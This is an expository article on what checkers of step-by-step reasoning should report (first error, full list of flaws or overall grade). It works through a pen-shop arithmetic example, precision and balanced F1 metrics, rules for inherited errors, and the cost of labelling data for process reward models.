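# First error, full list of flaws or overall grade: what a checker of reasoning, proofs and code should report

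## What can a checker report about a flawed piece of work?

A checker is the person or model that judges a piece of work, as opposed to its author. Teachers do this when they mark homework, mathematicians when they referee proofs, and programmers when they review their colleagues' code. A checker can name the first error and stop, list every flaw, or give the whole piece a single grade and leave the author to find out where it went wrong. Most people who mark work mix these forms without much thought, but the forms take different amounts of effort to produce, and an author can do quite different things with each.

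Language models now do a good deal of this checking, and much of what they check comes from other models. People can't keep up with it all. AI safety researchers call the broader problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two definitions of it. The first, from 2016, is about making good use of limited human supervision, and the second, from 2022, is about supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. The output may be too long or too hard for people to check, and Bodkin and colleagues expect length to overwhelm people well before difficulty does.

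Some evidence for that comes from software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests, the proposed code changes that reviewers read, grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals held steady at around half of all pull requests, so a larger share of the remaining human reviews gave only a bare grade. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many kinds of defect.

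In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. A reader can't referee all 722 manuscripts line by line, and has to decide what to ask a checker for.

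### The pen shop

The three reports are easiest to compare on a sum small enough to do by hand. A shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pens at 2 dollars a pen. It pays 50 dollars in rent and 30 in wages. What is its profit? Someone answers in four steps:

1. The shop sells 12 × 8 = 96 pens.
2. Revenue is 96 × 2 = 182 dollars.
3. Costs are 50 + 30 = 90 dollars.
4. Profit is 182 − 90 = 92 dollars.

Revenue should be 192 and costs should be 80, so the true profit is 112. Steps 2 and 3 each contain an "own error", a mistake made in the step itself. Step 4 has an "inherited error", because its subtraction is correct and its result is wrong only because its inputs were wrong. The two dependent OpenAI manuscripts had much the same problem as step 4.

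A checker who reports the first error answers "step 2" and stops. Researchers who test language models as checkers often use this format. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 step-by-step solutions to maths problems, had experts mark the earliest wrong step in each, and asked models to give its position, or −1 if every step was correct. They labelled only the first error because later steps are hard to label when they depend on a wrong value. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) sets the same task but warns that the first step that looks wrong may not be the first that is wrong. For example, a shopkeeper who expected a profit of about 110 dollars would report step 4, two steps after the first mistake.

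A checker who writes a full list names steps 2 and 3, usually notes how serious each flaw is, and may add that step 4 inherits both. The marking rule determines whether step 4 counts as a separate flaw.

A checker who gives an overall grade writes "wrong", or perhaps "2 out of 4", without saying where the mistakes are. The grade can also depend on whether it is for the answer or the reasoning. Suppose step 2 had come out at 202. The profit would then be 202 − 90 = 112, which is right because the two mistakes cancel, so the work would pass on its answer but not on its reasoning. Correct answers with flawed reasoning are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues took 500 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, all with correct final answers, and their experts found a wrong step in 51.8% of them. For grade-school problems the figure was 3.5%.

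The reports differ in how much they help the author fix the sum. If she knows only the first error, she changes 182 to 192 and gets 192 − 90 = 102, which is still wrong. She needs a second round of checking to learn that the costs are also wrong. With the full list, she corrects both steps and reaches 112 in one round. If she is told only "wrong", she has to recheck all four steps herself.

Checkers don't always agree on what counts as a flaw. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if the solution's validity depends on it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise gives no credit to a step that rests on a claim without enough support. But *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which labels solutions to physics problems, lets a plausible claim stand even if its justification is incomplete. A proof whose only fault is an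 unproved but true claim in step 3 could have its first error at step 3 under the first two rules and no error under the third.

The location a checker can report also depends on how the work is divided into steps. If the author had written the pen-shop answer as one long line, the checker could only have reported "step 1". Zheng and colleagues found that models split their solutions very unevenly, and used another model to re-divide them so that each step was one complete piece of reasoning.

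### Scoring the checker

The two usual measures for a list are precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of real flaws that the checker reports. If the real flaws in the pen shop example are the two own errors, in steps 2 and 3, a checker who lists steps 1, 2 and 3 has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. A checker who lists only step 2 correctly reports the first error and has a precision of 1, but has a recall of only 1/2 because the list omits step 3.

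The same ideas apply to whole solutions. Suppose a checker reads 20 solutions, 10 flawed and 10 sound. It flags 8 of the flawed ones and correctly identifies the first error in 6 of them. It also flags 3 of the sound ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 8 alarms on 10 flawed solutions | 0.80 |
| Precision | 8 of 11 alarms fall on flawed solutions | 0.73 |
| False alarm rate | 3 alarms on 10 sound solutions | 0.30 |
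| Exact-location accuracy | right step in 6 of 10 flawed solutions | 0.60 |
| Balanced F1, any alarm counts | harmonic mean of 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Balanced F1, right step required | harmonic mean of 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.65 |

The 0.70 in the last two rows is the checker's accuracy on sound work, 7 out of 10. If a is the accuracy on sound items and b the accuracy on flawed ones, balanced F1 is 2ab / (a + b). Zheng and colleagues call this F1, but the F1 in statistics textbooks combines precision with recall. Pandit and colleagues added the word "balanced" to avoid the confusion. First-error tests use the stricter version, in which an alarm at the wrong step gets no credit.

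The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two inputs, so a checker that flags everything gets a recall of 1 but a balanced F1 of 0. Some models come close to this. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check 237 physics solutions, of which 107 contained an error. DeepSeek-v4-flash flagged 94.5% of the solutions. It had the highest recall of the eight, 0.972, but passed only 7.8% of the sound solutions, which gives a balanced F1 of about 0.14. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a lower recall, 0.726, but passed 96.1% of the sound solutions, for a balanced F1 of about 0.83.

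Recall figures from real work need the same caution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* looks back at earlier failures of the company's claude.ai service and estimates that its model Claude would have spotted about one in three of the bugs responsible if it had reviewed every code change. That estimate doesn't measure how many false alarms engineers would have had to read to find those bugs.

Precision has a different weakness. It changes with the share of the work that is flawed. If the checker in the table reviews 10 flawed solutions and 90 sound ones, it still catches 8 of the flawed ones but raises 27 false alarms. Its precision drops from 0.73 to 0.23, although the checker is as good as before. Precision measured on a test set that is half flawed is therefore a bad guide to precision on a codebase where most changes are fine.

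Exact-location accuracy is worth tracking separately because noticing that a piece of work contains an error is much easier than locating it. Without an answer key, the eight models in the physics study had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.637 and a mean exact-location accuracy of 0.261. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a and b, and guessing scores 0.5.) Yeadon and colleagues calculated that a program that only compared each final answer with the correct one would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888. That is higher than any of the eight models scored without the key, but the program could not locate any errors.

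### Working out one report from another

Some of these reports contain others. A marker can label each step 1 for wrong or 0 for fine. If only a step's own errors count, the labels for the pen shop are 0, 1, 1, 0. A complete set of labels gives both the first error, which is the position of the first 1, and the verdict, which is "wrong" if any label is 1. The first error also gives the verdict, because any answer other than "no error" means the work is flawed. Neither the first error nor the verdict depends on how the marker treats inherited errors. A strict marker who also fails step 4 would write 0, 1, 1, 1, and the first 1 is still in second place.

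The full list of flaws generally can't be recovered from the overall grade or the first error. Four steps can be labeled right or wrong in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and an overall grade of "wrong" rules out only the one in which every step is right. If the first error is at step 2, then step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong, but there are still four ways to label the other two steps. In general, a first error at step k of n leaves up to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ possible lists, so the author learns less about the rest of the work when the first error comes earlier.

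To give partial credit, a checker has to decide how many points to deduct for each flaw, which plain labels don't specify. One teacher takes off a point for each arithmetic slip and gives the pen-shop answer 8 out of 10. Another takes off four points for a wrong revenue figure and gives it 5. Both teachers have the same list of flaws but disagree about severity. The author can't recover the list from the grade either, because 8 out of 10 could equally mean one slip worth two points.

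Pandit and colleagues applied these relations in Hard2Verify. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models of 2025 had written for recent olympiad-level problems. The researchers then scored 29 models as checkers on labelling every step, giving a verdict on the whole solution, and naming the first error. They computed the verdicts from the step labels, by the rule above. GPT-5, the strongest checker, had a balanced F1 of 85.8 out of 100 on step labels, 89.5 on verdicts and 69.7 on first errors. Verdicts are scored most leniently, since a checker that objects to the wrong step of a flawed solution still gets the verdict right.

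Pandit and colleagues also compared two ways of getting a first error out of a model, which should in principle be equivalent. They either asked for it directly or asked for a label on every step and took the first one marked wrong. Of the 23 models with results for both, 12 had a higher balanced F1 with the full labels and 11 had a lower one. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. They suspect that having to label each step makes a model examine it more closely, which helps only if the model is good enough to judge the step. The weaker checkers in their test tended to mark nearly every step as correct. They advise trying both prompts on whichever model will do the checking.

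## If one step is wrong, how should the later steps be judged?

Step 4 of the pen-shop answer correctly subtracts one wrong number from another (182 − 90 = 92). A checker who lists every flaw has to decide how to judge that step, while one who reports only the first error or only a grade does not. Researchers who label every step also have to decide, and they have done so in different ways.

A fifth step helps to tell their rules apart. Suppose the author had added: "5. A full box sells for 8 × 2 = 16 dollars." This is true, and it uses only numbers from the question, so the earlier mistakes don't affect it. Four rules are in use:

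- Everything-after rule: every step from the first error onwards is wrong.
- Inheritance rule: a step is wrong if it contains an own error or uses an earlier result that is wrong.
- Carried-forward rule: a step is wrong only if it contains an own error. The checker accepts whatever numbers or claims the step starts from.
- Stopping rule: the checker labels the steps up to and including the first error, and gives the rest no label.

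| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Recall of a list naming steps 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything-after | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 2/4 |
| Inheritance | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 2/3 |
| Carried-forward | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | 2/2 |
| Stopping | right | wrong | – | – | – | 1/1, with step 3 unscored |

The last column shows the same list from the same checker in every row. So recall figures from two test sets are hard to compare unless both sets use the same rule.

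The everything-after rule is popular partly because it needs only the position of the first error. For one experiment, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) took PRM800K, a public collection of maths solutions in which people had marked the first error, and labelled every later step wrong. The rule gives step 3 of the pen shop example the right label only by luck, since it would have labelled that step wrong even if the author had added up the costs properly.

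The stopping rule avoids such false labels, but it also leaves the real mistake in step 3 out of the data. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule as the conventional way to prepare training data for process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution.

School examiners call the carried-forward rule "error carried forward". A pupil loses marks for a slip once and keeps the marks for later work that is sound. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with laboratory protocols. Part of its training uses pairs of protocols that differ in one field of one step. Only the altered step is labelled wrong, and later steps keep their "correct" labels. This suits protocols because the steps are instructions, so someone who repairs the altered field has nothing else to rewrite. In the pen shop example, by contrast, someone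 who fixes steps 2 and 3 must still replace the old numbers in step 4.

### Tracing what each step uses

To apply the inheritance rule, a checker has to know which earlier results each step uses, and the order of the steps doesn't show that. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph that links each step to its premises. A step's premises are a set of earlier steps that is enough by itself to verify the step, but no longer enough if any member is removed. The question counts as step 0, which any step may use.

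In the pen shop example, step 2 uses step 1 as a premise, and step 4 uses steps 2 and 3. Steps 1, 3 and 5 depend only on the question. Mukherjee and colleagues sort the steps into three classes. A correct step contains no mistake and has only correct premises. A step with its own mistake is a "native error". A valid step with at least one incorrect premise inherits an error, and they call it an "accumulation error". A sixth step that divided the 92 dollars by 12 boxes would be another accumulation error, because its premise, step 4, is incorrect.

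The method first uses a language model to list the premises of each step. The model then checks each step's calculations in isolation and its logic against those premises alone. Finally, a graph search finds the steps that passed their own check but have a faulty premise, and marks them as accumulation errors.

These labels are enough to produce a list under any of the four rules. The carried-forward list contains only the native errors, and the inheritance list adds the accumulation errors. The other two lists depend only on the position of the first native error. A checker who records inherited errors separately, linking each to its source, therefore doesn't have to choose a rule in advance.

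Counting inherited errors can make the list of errors much longer. Mukherjee and colleagues built a test set of 607 model-written solutions to problems from four maths collections. OpenAI's o1-preview model labelled the steps, and two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and disputed 4 premise annotations and 5 error annotations. The set contains 2,134 correct steps, 764 own errors and 741 inherited ones. Counting the inherited errors raises the share of wrong steps from 21% to 41%.

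These solutions were nearly linear. They had 7.3 steps on average, and the longest path of dependencies averaged 6.0. In such work nearly every later step depends on earlier ones, so the everything-after and inheritance rules will usually agree. The two rules should disagree more on work with independent parts, such as a proof by cases or a code change that touches several files.

The researchers compared a model that saw the whole solution so far with one that saw only the premises it had identified. The figures below cover grade-school problems where the solution's final answer was wrong.

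| Checker | What it saw | Correct steps identified | Own errors identified | Inherited errors identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | whole solution so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | whole solution so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Part of the gain on inherited errors comes from assigning labels automatically. A model that reads the whole solution has to notice that a sound subtraction starts from a wrong number, then pick the right label for it. With the graph, the model only has to catch the faulty premise, and the label follows. The gain on steps' own errors is better evidence that irrelevant context distracts a checker.

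For smaller models, the gain came with more false alarms. On fully correct grade-school solutions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 65.4% when it was given only premises, while GPT-4o's rose from 98.3% to 99.8%. These models all date from 2024, so the absolute figures probably understate what current checkers can do.

The graph also has to be accurate. GPT-4o found 94% of the true premises in grade-school solutions and 90% in harder competition problems, but only 86% and 69% of the premises it reported were real. Mukherjee and colleagues consider missing premises the more serious fault, since an extra premise doesn't stop a checker from verifying the step. But if the extra premise is a wrong step, the final stage will mislabel a sound step as an inherited error.

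Some steps mention a wrong result without relying on it. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found many of these when they labelled 23,497 steps of model-written reasoning about audio clips for *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*. They marked a later step wrong if it made a new error, or if it took an earlier error as fact and used it to move the argument forward, for instance to rule out an answer. Steps that only restated or organised the reasoning so far counted as correct.

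An inherited error also gets the same type as the error it came from. If step 2 reports a dog bark that isn't in the recording, and step 5 picks an answer because of the bark, both are existence errors, meaning errors about whether a sound exists. This shows the author where the trouble began, but it also means that one imagined bark adds four errors to the count if three later steps rely on it. In this benchmark, 32% of the wrong steps are existence errors and 9% are reasoning errors, but both figures include inherited errors, so they aren't shares of original mistakes.

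Zhao and colleagues also told the models that drafted the labels to ignore a false claim unless a later step relies on it or it appears in the final answer. If step 5 of the pen shop example had wrongly given the price of a box as 18 dollars, it would have counted as correct because nothing uses that price. This rule makes sense for studying how models reach wrong answers, but it is a poor rule for a full list because the author would presumably want to know that the price is wrong. It can also change which step counts as the first error. If the author had opened with the false box price, the first error would still have been the revenue step, and a checker could only have known this after reading to the end.

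### Solutions that correct themselves

Many language models now write long chains of reasoning in which they notice a mistake and go back. Suppose the pen-shop author continues: "6. Wait, 96 × 2 is 192 and 50 + 30 is 80, so the profit is 192 − 80 = 112." Under the everything-after rule, this step counts as wrong, even though it calculates the correct profit from the correct numbers.

Yang and colleagues tested whether existing process reward models could handle such repairs. They made two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other the solutions contained wrong steps that later steps corrected. They measured how often each model judged the solutions to be correct.

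| Process reward model | Accuracy with no mistakes | Accuracy with repaired mistakes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% | 52 points |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% | 34 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

Every solution was correct, so the test measures only false alarms, and a model that approved everything would have scored 100% on both sets. Difficulty may also explain part of the drop, because harder problems in the researchers' data led to longer solutions with more rethinking.

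The largest drop also can't simply be attributed to labels that stop at the first error, because MathShepherd was trained on a different kind of label. For each step, a model completes the solution several times from that point, and the step is labeled right if any completion reaches the correct answer. A completion may fix an earlier mistake, in which case the wrong step is labeled right. When Yang and colleagues had two different models write the completions for 1,000 solutions, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as the solutions got longer.

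They proposed two rules for the steps that follow a mistake:

- Error propagation: the step is wrong if it builds on the earlier mistake and neither corrects it nor starts a new approach.
- Error cessation: the step is right if it corrects the earlier mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

In the pen shop example, step 4 is wrong by propagation and step 6 is right by cessation. Step 5, the price of a box, fits neither definition, because it doesn't build on a mistake, correct one or start a new approach to the profit. A partial correction is also hard to classify. If step 6 had said "96 × 2 is 192, so the profit is 192 − 90 = 102", it would have corrected one mistake and inherited the other. A premise graph handles both cases, since step 5 has no faulty premise and the partial correction still depends on step 3.

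The researchers wrote the two rules into a prompt for a reasoning model, collected 1.7 million labelled samples and trained a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. The rules take some skill to apply. Human annotators accepted 96.3% of the labels from OpenAI's o1, but only 66.8% of those from GPT-4o.

In the main test, each model had to pick the best of 64 candidate solutions to each problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the new model's picks were correct 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best older model. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, it tied with MathShepherd at 26.7%. When another model supplied ten candidates per AIME problem, at most two of them correct, the new model picked a correct one for 53.3% of problems, compared with 36.7% for the best older model.

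It also led at labelling individual steps, with an F1 of 0.828 against 0.768. (This is the standard F1 for identifying correct steps, not the balanced F1.) This lead is harder to interpret because the test labels follow the new rules, so an older model loses points for having learned a different rule as well as for judging badly.

Yang and colleagues also tested how much the later labels help. They trained one version on all the labels and another on the same solutions with the labels cut off after the first error. On MATH500, the later labels added between 0.2 and 2.2 percentage points, depending on the number of candidates. A third version also stopped at the first error but had extra solutions, so that it trained on as many labelled steps as the first. It did better than the fully labelled version with 16 and 32 candidates, equally well with 64 and worse with 8. So on MATH500 the later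 labels seem to help mainly by providing more training data per solution, and someone with plenty of solutions could do about as well by labelling more of them only as far as the first error.

On AIME the full labels stayed ahead of the extra solutions, but only by one or two problems out of 30. Some other evidence suggests that repairs matter more on hard problems. The new model's lead over the average of the older ones grew from 0.4 points on grade-school problems, where solutions had about 7 steps, to 8 points on AIME, where they had about 26 steps.

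For simple arithmetic, a program can check whether an earlier mistake still affects the result. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) asked the model after each step what remained of the original expression, and computed its value. A step counted as correct only if that value matched the value of the original expression. The pen-shop profit is 12 × 8 × 2 − (50 + 30) = 112. After step 2 the remaining expression is 182 − (50 + 30) = 102, so step 2 counts as wrong, and so do later steps until a repair brings the value back to 112.

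This avoids the work of tracing premises, but it can miss a mistake that cancels an earlier one. If revenue were 202, as in the earlier example, the expression after step 3 would equal 112, and the step with the second mistake would pass. Keeping only the steps on which the program and a language-model judge agreed gave the researchers some protection against this.

### Labelling prefixes instead of steps

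Jia and colleagues argue against labelling the steps after an error individually, because those steps inherit the error and their individual correctness becomes ill-defined. They label prefixes instead. A prefix is the question plus the first t steps, and its label yₜ is 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't.

The five prefixes of the pen-shop answer are labeled 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The everything-after rule gives the same numbers, but with a different meaning. As a prefix label, the last 1 means only that the answer so far contains a mistake, which is true. It doesn't imply that the price of a box is wrong.

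Under this definition, adding a step can't remove an error from the prefix, so yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ, and the label of a whole solution is the maximum of its prefix labels. Jia and colleagues use this link between step labels and the overall grade to train process reward models on whether the final answer was right, without anyone labelling steps. Jia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had an average balanced F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, the first-error test from Zheng and colleagues. The next best method that worked from final answers scored 38.1.

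Because of these properties, the labels for a four-step solution can form only five sequences: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. Each sequence corresponds to one possible answer to where the first error is, counting "no error". Prefix labels therefore give the same information as a first-error report, and they contain no information about the mistake in step 3.

The argument that later correctness is ill-defined works best for step 4. That step is true as a subtraction but false as a claim about the shop, and the carried-forward and inheritance rules each use one of those readings. The argument doesn't work for step 3, because 50 + 30 isn't 90 regardless of the revenue figure. It assumes that later steps inherit the first error, which is true only of steps that depend on that error. That assumption is a reasonable approximation for the nearly straight-line solutions that Mukherjee and colleagues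 studied.

This labelling fails when a solution corrects itself. After step 6, the pen-shop answer has reached 112 dollars using correct numbers, but the label stays at 1 because the prefix still contains the earlier mistakes. Jia and colleagues accept this and limit their main argument to reasoning without self-correction.

Training on final answers may still work despite some of these cases. One experiment replaced up to 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones but kept the "correct" labels, which is the same kind of mismatch that a repaired solution creates. The average balanced F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This shows that training can tolerate some bad labels, but not that the trained model would judge repaired solutions well.

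For reasoning with repairs, they outline an untested extension. The checker would keep a graph of the claims still in force, delete whatever the author takes back, and determine whether the current graph contains an error. Step 6 deletes 182, 90 and 92, so the label returns to 0. The checker would then judge each step by how it changes the estimated probability of an error. A fall means the step repaired something, a rise means it introduced or worsened an error, and no change means it was neutral.

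This would recognise the repair in step 6 but would still have trouble with step 3. The graph already contains an error after step 2, so a checker that was certain of that error would find no change when step 3 added a second one, and would rate the step as neutral.

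## What does each kind of report cost to produce?

People who label model-written solutions step by step usually stop at the first error. This practice goes back to two early papers on process reward models. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a model's answers to grade-school problems next to a reference solution. They asked the annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that stated something false or had to be undone to reach the right answer. The researchers labelled all steps before the marked one correct, and the marked step and all later ones incorrect.

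A single mark labelled a whole solution, and 1,560 solutions gave 9,856 step labels. It was harder to find people who could place that mark, as only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test. The researchers later threw out about a fifth of the data, largely because four of the 21 disagreed too often with the others.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. One is that the paper compares reward models trained on step labels with reward models trained on a grade for the whole solution. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, because every step is right. For a flawed one, both show that a mistake exists, and the first-error label adds only its location. Labels for the later steps would have given the step-labelled models a further advantage and made the comparison harder to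 interpret.

The other reason was that, without an answer key, grading a solution as wrong takes a person as much reading as locating its first mistake. The person has to find a mistake to know the solution is wrong, and someone who reads in order finds the first one first. In Lightman and colleagues' own experiment, a program usually graded the final answers, so most grades required no human reading. They acknowledged this, but expected easily checked answers to be less common in more complex fields.

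The PRM800K dataset contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. In the first phase of data collection, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point, and could write their own if all were bad. They often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress, and this phase supplied only about 5% of the labels. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first step they rated negative.

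Lightman and colleagues also saved labour by mostly showing people solutions that their best reward model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. In a smaller simulation, where a large model supplied the labels instead of people, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

Later researchers treated the stopping rule as a finding. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, cite Lightman and colleagues for the view that labels up to the first error are enough to train a process reward model. Lightman and colleagues had shown that such labels work well but hadn't compared them with labels that cover the whole solution.

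### Reading up to the first mistake

How much reading does stopping save? Suppose each step of an n-step solution has the same chance p of containing an own error, whatever came before it. As Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, point out, the position of the first error then follows a geometric distribution. The checker reads step t only if the t − 1 steps before it are all sound, which has probability (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹. Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of steps read:

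1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

For 20 steps and p = 0.1, this is (1 − 0.9²⁰) / 0.1, or 8.8 steps. A full list requires checking all 20. The table shows how this difference changes with the quality of the work.

| Chance of an error per step | Steps read before stopping, out of 20 | Own errors in the solution | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
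| 0.05 | 12.8 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 1.00 |

All the figures are averages. Stopping at the first error saves a lot of reading on bad work but almost none on good work, because a checker has to read a sound solution to the end before answering "no error". At p = 0.01, 82% of solutions are sound.

The last two columns matter just as much, because stopping at the first error reduces the reading per solution but not the reading per error. At p = 0.1, the checker who stops reads 8.8 steps and reports 0.88 errors, while the one who writes a full list reads 20 steps and reports 2, so both read ten steps per error. With a fixed amount of reading time, a checker would find about as many errors by checking a few solutions fully as by checking more of them partly. This fits the MATH500 experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which extra first-error labels were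 about as useful as full ones.

The formula probably underestimates the work needed for a full list, since it treats every step as equally quick to judge. Steps after the first error take longer because the checker also has to work out which of them inherit it. But the formula also leaves out the extra rounds of checking an author needs if each report names only one error.

Stopping early also saves people more work than it saves models. A model that receives the whole solution in one call processes all 20 steps before it writes anything, so stopping early only shortens its output. A trained process reward model saves nothing by stopping early. Lightman and colleagues' model scores every step in a single pass over the solution, and the product of those scores serves as the grade, so the same pass produces the grade, the location of the error and a score for every step. But the scores after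 a mistake are less trustworthy, because people labelled almost no such steps for the model to learn from.

### What the missing labels hide

Ye and colleagues used 150 problems from the PRM800K test set, with 1,152 labelled steps, of which 129 (11.2%) contained an error. The labellers stopped at the first error in each solution, so the 129 errors come from 129 different solutions and the steps after them have no labels. The 11.2% is therefore the error rate for steps with no earlier error, not for all the steps in these solutions.

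The labels also give a misleading estimate of how often late steps go wrong. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with p = 0.02, and half are hard, with p = 0.2. At step 1, the average error rate is 11%. By step 11, about 82% of the easy solutions are still free of errors but only 11% of the hard ones are, so nearly all the solutions that still have labels are easy. The measured error rate at step 11 is about 4%. The error rate hasn't changed in any solution, but the drop in the average makes models look more careful in later steps.

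Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, located the first error in 22,000 wrong solutions and found that its relative position depended strongly on difficulty, coming earlier in harder problems.

First-error labels also can't show whether one mistake makes another more likely. For example, an author may well make further mistakes after misreading the question, but may not after a slip in multiplication. The formula above assumes that errors are independent, and testing this assumption requires labels for the work after the first error.

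### Searching for the break

A program that has the correct final answer can look for the first error without judging any of the steps. In the method behind MathShepherd's labels, a model (the completer) finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the steps so far pass if at least one completion reaches the correct answer. Testing every step of a 20-step solution with eight completions each takes 160 completions. Yang and colleagues labelled about a million steps this way for comparison with their own method. The labelling took roughly 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or 83 seconds per step.

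Luo and colleagues' method, OmegaPRM, uses a binary search instead. Suppose a 20-step solution has a wrong final answer and its first error is at step 7. The search could run as follows:

1. The completer continues from the end of step 10. All eight completions fail, so the break is in steps 1 to 10.
2. It continues from step 5. At least one completion succeeds, so the break is in steps 6 to 10.
3. It continues from step 8. All fail, which leaves steps 6 to 8.
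4. It continues from step 7. All fail, which leaves steps 6 and 7.
5. It continues from step 6. One succeeds, so the first error is at step 7.

Each probe roughly halves the range, so 20 steps need at most five probes, or 40 completions instead of 160. With k completions per probe and M steps, the number of completions grows in proportion to k log M rather than kM.

Sun and colleagues measured the saving on 800 wrong solutions. They compared a binary search with a sequential one, which tests the steps in order, and with their own adaptive version. The adaptive search starts earlier in the solution for harder problems and also varies the number of completions with difficulty.

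| Search | Probes per solution | Completions in total | Tokens generated per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 5.3 | 209,810 | 96,000 |
| Binary | 3.3 | 133,780 | 53,000 |
| Adaptive binary | 3.2 | 70,400 | 34,000 |

These solutions averaged only ten steps, so the benefit of halving the search range was limited. The adaptive version used only slightly fewer probes than ordinary binary search, and most of its extra saving came from generating fewer completions per probe.

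Luo and colleagues report a much larger gain. With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times the 200,000 that step-by-step probing produced. Binary search should account for only about a factor of 4, because they aimed to cut each solution into about 16 pieces, which takes 4 probes instead of 16. Much of the rest presumably comes from reuse, because OmegaPRM stores the completions and searches the wrong ones for errors too.

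The search works only if a broken prefix stays broken. Luo and colleagues say they assume no false positives or negatives. For the prefix labels of Jia and colleagues, the assumption holds by definition. A completer instead tests whether it can still reach the right answer, and this test can go wrong in two ways.

The completer may repair the error. Given the first two steps of the pen-shop answer, it might recompute 96 × 2 as 192, continue correctly and reach 112 dollars. The prefix then passes although step 2 is wrong, and the search moves on to later steps. The same happens if the author corrects the mistake before the point where the probe starts.

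The completer may also fail to finish a solution from a correct prefix because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. The search then continues among steps that contain no error.

Drawing more completions makes a sound prefix less likely to fail but a broken one more likely to pass. Suppose a completer succeeds from a sound prefix 20% of the time and repairs a broken one 5% of the time. With eight completions, a sound prefix fails with probability 0.8⁸ = 17%, and a broken one passes with probability 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%. With 16 completions, the figures are 3% and 56%. Such mistakes are especially harmful in a binary search because it never rechecks the half it has discarded. If a lucky repair lets the probe at step 10 pass in the example above, the search can only return a step from 11 to 20.

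Ding, Shi and colleagues (*SCAN*, 2025) found both kinds of mistake when they tested four completers against the human labels in ProcessBench, with eight completions per step. The predicted error location was too early mainly on questions the completer could rarely solve. On questions it usually solved, the predicted location was often close to the true one but tended to be late. They therefore softened the labels of the two steps before the predicted error, so that a reward model wouldn't be trained too strongly to rate those steps as correct.

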